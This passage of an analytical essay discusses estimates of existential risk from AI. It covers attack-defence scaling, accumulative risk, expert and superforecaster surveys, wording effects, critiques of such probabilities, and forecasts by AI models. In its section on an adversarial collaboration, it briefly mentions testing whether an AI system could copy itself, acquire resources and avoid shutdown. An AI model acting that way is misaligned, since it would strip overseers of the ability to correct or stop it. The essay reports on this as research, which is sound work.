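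Arms control could benefit too. Machine learning can search satellite pictures for new missile silos, or pick out the faint tremor of a secret nuclear test among thousands of small earthquakes, so a few analysts could watch far more sites. But no algorithm can reveal what is inside a closed building, and governments that refuse inspections will continue to refuse them. AI also creates a new verification problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody has a method for confirming that another country's military AI won't escalate a crisis. Counting copies of a program, as inspectors count warheads, would reveal little about what it would do in a war.

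### Whether attack or defence gains from scale

Many of these tools can both protect and harm. For example, a program that finds flaws can help both defenders and intruders. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe examined what happens when both sides invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender once it is high enough. They suggest this result could help explain the effects of AI wherever it mainly scales up what people can already do.

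A small example, not taken from their paper, shows why. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. The defender repairs every flaw he finds. The attacker gets in if he finds at least one that the defender missed, which has a probability of

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
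|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |

When attackers and defenders are both bad at finding flaws, attackers seldom find one they can use. Better tools help attackers at first, until defenders can find nearly every flaw and leave them nothing to use. The danger is greatest between these two stages, in the middle of the table, and AI might make that period short.

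The result also depends on who gets the better tools first. If the attacker finds 90% of flaws while the defender finds only half, the attacker gets in more than 99% of the time. If the defender instead finds 99%, the same attacker gets in about 9% of the time. Developers can therefore help by giving defenders early access to a powerful new model, provided the defenders install the repairs.

Disease may not follow this pattern. A company can patch millions of computers overnight, but nobody can immunise eight billion people that quickly. Physical defences such as clean indoor air and good masks might still scale in the defender's favour, because they work against many germs, including ones nobody has foreseen. Governments would have to put these defences in place before an outbreak, and most have not done so.

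Death rates from war show no clear long-term trend despite enormous changes in weapons. Some people find this reassuring, but *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, an online reply to this argument, correctly objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance between attack and defence. Nuclear weapons gave attackers a huge advantage over cities, yet they have killed almost nobody since 1945, because governments have chosen not to use them. A stable death rate may owe as much to deterrence as to defence, and deterrence doesn't stop a person who wants everyone to die.

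### Many small harms at once

RAND's study and most of the argument about superintelligence concern what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, in which one abrupt event ends humanity or ruins its prospects. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse. She compares the process to climate change, in which individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total.

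Her example is an imagined 2040 in which AI runs much of daily life. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it nearly impossible to agree on facts. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make worse pathogens. Governments respond with surveillance, which erodes trust further. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem might be manageable alone, but each makes the others harder to solve. People who no longer believe officials, for instance, may ignore a genuine warning about an epidemic.

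Kasirzadeh concludes that researchers should not treat everyday harms such as fraud and misinformation as a separate subject from existential risk. She may be right, because increases in the chance of failure at each of the three layers of defence against extinction multiply. If AI raised the chance of failure in prevention (*c*), response (*g*) and resilience (*e*) by 30% each, no single change would look dramatic, but the risk of extinction would rise by a factor of 1.3³, or about 2.2.

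Her scenario is a thought experiment, and she doesn't estimate how likely it is. It leads more naturally to collapse than to omnicide. Propaganda and unemployment could easily make governments worse at preventing and containing disasters, but they would have little effect on a fishing village in Tasmania that can feed itself, so *e* might hardly change. If only *c* and *g* rose, by 30% each, the risk would rise by 69%. Protective uses of AI can accumulate in the same way. If better screening, earlier warning and safer software lowered *c* and *g* by 30% each, the risk would fall by about half.

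## How large a share of the risk experts assign to AI

There are no past omnicides to count, so the published figures for AI's share of the risk are judgements. Researchers have collected them from specialists, experienced forecasters and, more recently, AI systems. The estimates for extinction or something about as bad range from about 0.1% to near certainty.

### The main estimates

In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled the participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimates were a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction caused by superintelligent AI. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution.

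Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) are the best known. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI that does not share human goals at one in ten. He thought each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since the book and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but did not calculate a new total.

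In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting near-term events. The median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI, and the median superforecaster 0.38%.

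AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has polled published AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest survey in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports a median estimate of a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, up from 5% a year earlier. The newest human forecasts, from May and June 2026, come from a standing panel of experts and superforecasters and appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

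| Date | Respondents | Outcome | Time span | Total risk | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 (historical) | Conference participants | Extinction | By 2100 | 19% | 5% |
| 2020 (historical) | Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 6 | 1 in 10 |
| 2022 (historical) | Tournament experts | Extinction | By 2100 | 6% | 3% |
| 2022 (historical) | Tournament superforecasters | Extinction | By 2100 | 1% | 0.38% |
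| 2023 (historical) | AI researchers | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | No limit | Not asked | 5% |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | No limit | Not asked | 10% |
| May–June 2026 | Forecasting panel's experts | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 10% | 5% |

AI's share of the total risk is about a quarter in the 2008 estimates, three fifths in Ord's book, half among the tournament's experts, nearly two fifths among its superforecasters, and half on the 2026 panel. These shares are rough, partly because the tournament experts' 3% for AI comes from AI specialists, while their 6% for the total comes from experts in every field.

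The causes also overlap. If a terrorist released a virus that an AI system had designed, one forecaster might blame AI and another biotechnology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that some of the panel's members thought AI was becoming so tied up with every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others counted the older dangers separately. Two people who expected the same future could therefore assign AI very different shares of the risk.

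### What counts as the bad outcome

None of the rows estimates the risk of omnicide specifically. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Ord's total includes permanent dictatorships, which need not kill anyone. The 2026 panel's threshold is about 830 million deaths, which would leave about 7.5 billion people alive.

The tournament also asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, so its forecasts can be used to roughly convert a risk of catastrophe into a risk of extinction. AI specialists gave 12% to such a catastrophe from AI and 3% to extinction, so they expected about one in four AI catastrophes to end the species. Superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.38%, or fewer than one in five. If the same ratios hold for the 2026 panel, the experts' 5% implies a risk of extinction from AI of about 1.3% by 2100. Superforecasters on that panel gave 2.4%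 to an AI catastrophe, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, so their implied risk of extinction is about 0.4%. The risk of omnicide would lie between the extinction and catastrophe figures.

Such ratios depend heavily on the cause. In 2008 the median respondent gave nuclear war a 10% chance of killing at least a billion people by 2100, but only a 1% chance of causing human extinction. The figures were 10% and 2% for the worst engineered pandemic, and 5% and 5% for superintelligent AI. This suggests that respondents expected any AI that killed a billion people to kill everyone. If so, AI's share of the risk should grow as the outcome gets worse. That share rose from 24% of catastrophic risk to 38% of extinction risk among the tournament's superforecasters, but fell from 60% to 50% among its experts.

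People also change which outcome an estimate refers to when they repeat it. The Forecasting Research Institute writes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction. In September 2025 he actually gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes far short of extinction. His colleague Evan Hubinger specifically put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10% in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That implies a hazard rate above 1% a year. It also far exceeds the 2% chance that the panel's median expert gave a much milder event, an AI catastrophe by 2050.

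Experts give higher percentages when smaller disasters count. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. A financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. The 2026 panel's median estimate was a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

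### How the question changes the answer

The 2023 AI Impacts survey shows the effect of wording better than a comparison between surveys could, because the researchers gave different questions to random groups of the same population. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report answers to four questions about extremely bad outcomes:

| Probability requested | Answers | Median | Mean |
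|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects, such as extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

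The share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% ranged from 37.8% on the first question to 51.4% on the last. The usual headline, that between 38% and 51% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster, therefore combines answers to different questions.

The answers in the last two columns are inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be more likely, yet the people asked about it gave higher numbers. Naming a mechanism probably made the danger easier to picture. Respondents were also inconsistent about dates. In their combined forecasts, machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but did not reach a 50% chance of being able to take over every *occupation* until 2116.

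The way a question is asked can change the public's estimates much more. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. When the question included examples of very unlikely events and their odds, the estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so their estimates would presumably change less, but nobody knows how much less.

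Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and refused to take part. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some asked respondents to assume that machines would outperform people at everything. His first complaint is fair, since a questionnaire full of disasters may make disaster seem more likely. The assumption about machines matters less than it seems, because the question that included it had the lowest mean of the four.

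### Who answers

About 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part in 2023. For the newest round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. According to Portfolio, its researchers think that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to invite. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may also attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

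A group's average estimate depends partly on who chooses to join the group. People at a Harvard event about existential risk from AI answered a question close to the one in the second row above. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. Slightly different wording and two more years of AI progress may explain part of the gap, but people who already worried about AI were also more likely to attend. Even specialists in catastrophic risk are self-selected to some extent, since few people would spend a career on a danger they thought negligible.

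A researcher can give extinction a high probability, such as 10%, and still worry more about other problems, such as false information, which is already spreading. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when they could write down whatever concerned them most, Portfolio reports. The researcher who read most of the replies writes in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that respondents' concerns were "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than talk of extinction suggests.

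### A tournament meant to produce agreement

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether such differences would persist after long discussion. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could win money for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. A correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded, so on the long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what others would answer.

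After several months the two groups still disagreed widely, most of all on AI, where the specialists' estimate of the risk of extinction was eight times the superforecasters'. The Institute then brought together 22 people to examine the disagreement, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither side came much closer to the other's view. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

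The 22 also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer to even a top question like this would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point. The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon and how suddenly AI could do such damage.

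The estimates depended partly on how the study defined catastrophe. A takeover that killed billions of people but left a working economy might not meet its strict definition. When the organisers asked for the probability that more than 60% of people would die within some five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median rose to 32% and the sceptics' to 1%. That event is closer to omnicide, though it would still leave up to 3.3 billion survivors.

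### How the forecasters have scored

Events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall. Individual forecasters did much better than members of the public but no better than a formula based on the assumption that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably.

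Nearly all the forecasters underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The median superforecaster had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and the median expert 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. For example, superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

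More recent forecasts show the same pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions about the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts had done better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which is some reason to think their figures for extinction are also too low, because most forecasters expect fast progress to be more dangerous than slow progress. But someone could misjudge when AI would solve olympiad problems and still be right that it won't kill everyone. Within the tournament, the Institute found no link between how accurate people were on the settled questions and how high they put any of the long-term risks. More questions will come due in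 2030, but the results can't settle who was right about 2100.

### Rankings without a total

Some assessments compare the dangers without adding them up. RAND published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024 for the US Department of Homeland Security, after Congress required one by law. It covers asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change and AI. For each, RAND's researchers looked at how likely it was, how much harm it could do and how good the evidence was.

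RAND concluded that catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the following decade. The increase comes from dangers that people create or influence, while the threat from supervolcanoes stays much the same. RAND treats AI both as a danger of its own and as something that could make wars and pandemics worse. The evidence about AI was among the least certain, and AI's percentage share of the risk can't be calculated from RAND's findings. The lack of a figure may matter little to a government deciding what to prepare for, since it can store food or monitor diseases without knowing the odds of extinction.

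The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that veterans of the first atomic bomb project founded in 1945, expresses its judgement of the danger as a time on its Doomsday Clock. In January 2026 it set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, four seconds closer than the year before and the closest ever. In 1991, after the Cold War, the clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight. The 2026 statement focuses most on nuclear weapons and also covers climate change, biological threats and AI. It says AI largely worsens the other dangers, through military use, help with designing pathogens, and false information.

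The Doomsday Clock is a warning to the public, and nobody can convert its seconds into a probability. Midnight stands for a global catastrophe that the *Bulletin* has never precisely defined. The *Bulletin* does not claim that the world is twelve times as dangerous as in 1991, as it would be if the distance to midnight were proportional to safety.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

In 2020, S. J. Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed ten methods that researchers had used to estimate the probability of existential dangers, from one person's opinion to detailed models of how a disaster unfolds. They judged each method by its rigour, how it handled uncertainty, how easy it was to carry out and how useful its results were, and found that none was best on all four. They mainly complained that people kept citing poorly made estimates when better techniques were available. A fault tree,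 for example, breaks a disaster into the separate failures that would have to happen, so critics can challenge each step.

Seth Baum replied in the same journal that the easiest methods tend to give the worst results, so better estimates will take more work. He also thought that a probability was only sometimes necessary. An official can adopt a cheap measure without an estimate if it would reduce the risk, however large or small that risk is. This reasoning is sensible for laboratory safety or better masks, but it doesn't help in deciding on a costly measure such as stopping AI development.

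Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more strongly to the AI figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), they argue that credible probabilities come from a tested method, and that none exists for extinction by AI. They say that readers would ask for evidence if the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, but that people often accept a number about AI without it. They worry that governments might restrict people's freedom based on a guess. They do not oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

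Experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are hard to test against outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives each of many independent disasters a 1% chance, and none happens. The forecaster would need about 300 such cases to have good evidence, at the usual 95% level, that 1% was too high. Extinction from AI is a single case, and if it happened, there might be nobody left to record it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, thinks we might learn something about larger losses from smaller ones, which people can observe. He also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

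However, a government that ignores the danger is also guessing, because it is acting as if the probability were low. Ord gives numbers partly because a phrase like "serious risk" could mean 1% to one reader and 50% to another, and a number at least makes the disagreement visible. Narayanan and Kapoor show that a drastic policy needs better support than a survey median, but not that the danger is small.

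David Thorstad, who disputes the time of perils, has argued in a series of essays, *Exaggerating the Risks*, that leading estimates are too high. He examines how writers arrived at particular figures and often finds little support for them. Ord, for instance, puts the risk from climate change at one in a thousand, although he found no plausible way for it to end humanity. Thorstad also notes that attention has moved from dangers that scientists can study well, such as asteroids, to ones like AI, where the evidence is hard to examine, a shift he calls "regression to the inscrutable".

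Thorstad's critics can answer that a danger is not small just because it is hard to measure. Better knowledge lowered researchers' estimates of the risk from asteroids, but it gave people new reasons to fear hydrogen bombs. Thorstad is most convincing when he criticizes individual estimates. Showing that a writer had poor grounds for 10% does not establish the true figure, which could be well below 1% or above 10%.

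Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp question what the estimates are meant to measure. In *Democratising Risk* they argue that the field's usual definition of existential risk depends on values that few people share. On Bostrom's original definition, humanity could live fairly and sustainably for a billion years and still suffer an existential catastrophe if it never reached the highest possible level of technology. They propose separating the study of extinction from theories about what would make the future valuable. They also argue that researchers who study threats one at a time can miss how societies become vulnerable.

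The first objection applies much more to Ord's total than to the tournament's, because people can count deaths without agreeing about the ideal future. The second applies to both, because a forecaster who adds up separate causes may leave out a war that lets an epidemic spread, or count it twice.

The way organisers combine answers can change a result. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters with a strong record, estimated several possible precursors of existential catastrophe. For accidental biological or chemical disasters, its members' figures included 10%, 2% and 0.8%, and one of the comments beside the estimate was "Vibes". The group used the geometric mean, which gives less weight to a single high answer, and got 2.6%. The ordinary average of the three figures is 4.3%.

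AI systems now make such forecasts too. In September 2026 the median forecast from four leading models was 12.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 19% for one from any cause, which gives AI nearly two thirds of the total. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers from 241 models to the AI Impacts question. The median AI researcher's latest answer is also 10%, but this agreement adds little, because the models learned from text that includes human estimates and may largely be repeating them. The Forecasting Research Institute says that one model matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026. That is better evidence of forecasting skill, but only on questions that events can settle.

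### Whether any estimate measures growth

Most of these figures are for a single expected future, so they cannot show whether more human influence means more risk. The 2026 panel comes closest to showing this, because its members gave separate forecasts for slow AI progress, in which AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical work.

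| Median expert forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk by 2100 | About 30% | 67% |

The experts think an AI catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely if AI progress is rapid as if it is slow (10% against 2%). In the rapid scenario, their median for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. In the slow scenario, AI's 2% was 30% of the total risk, which implies a total of nearly 7% and again leaves about 5% for other causes. Subtracting medians gives only a rough figure, but the experts seem to think that rapid AI progress would add its own danger without making the other dangers much smaller. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes AI will protect people from war and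 disease.

The comparison covers only one kind of technical capability and leaves out population, the size of the economy and damage to the environment. The two worlds might also differ in other ways, since rapid progress is more likely where companies race and governments hesitate. The four AI models made a narrower comparison. When each assumed that AI capabilities in March 2027 would be well above its own median forecast, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

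Changes over time are a poor substitute. The median estimate for extinction fell from 19% in 2008 to 6% and 1% in 2022, while the economy and technology grew, but the respondents were different. AI Impacts has at least repeated its question, and the mean answer rose from 15.7% in 2022 to 16.2% in 2023 and 18.3% at the end of 2024. The median doubled between 2023 and the end of 2024, but this exaggerates the change. People favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small shift in answers near the middle can move the median from one to the other.

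The lowest estimates still support the more modest claim that the present is more dangerous than the distant past. The superforecasters' 1% by 2100 is about 1 in 7,800 a year, roughly eleven times the cautious upper bound on the risk of natural extinction. None of these surveys can show how the risk responds to growth as a whole, because none asked the same forecasters about omnicide under different paths for population, output and the environment, with AI progress held fixed.
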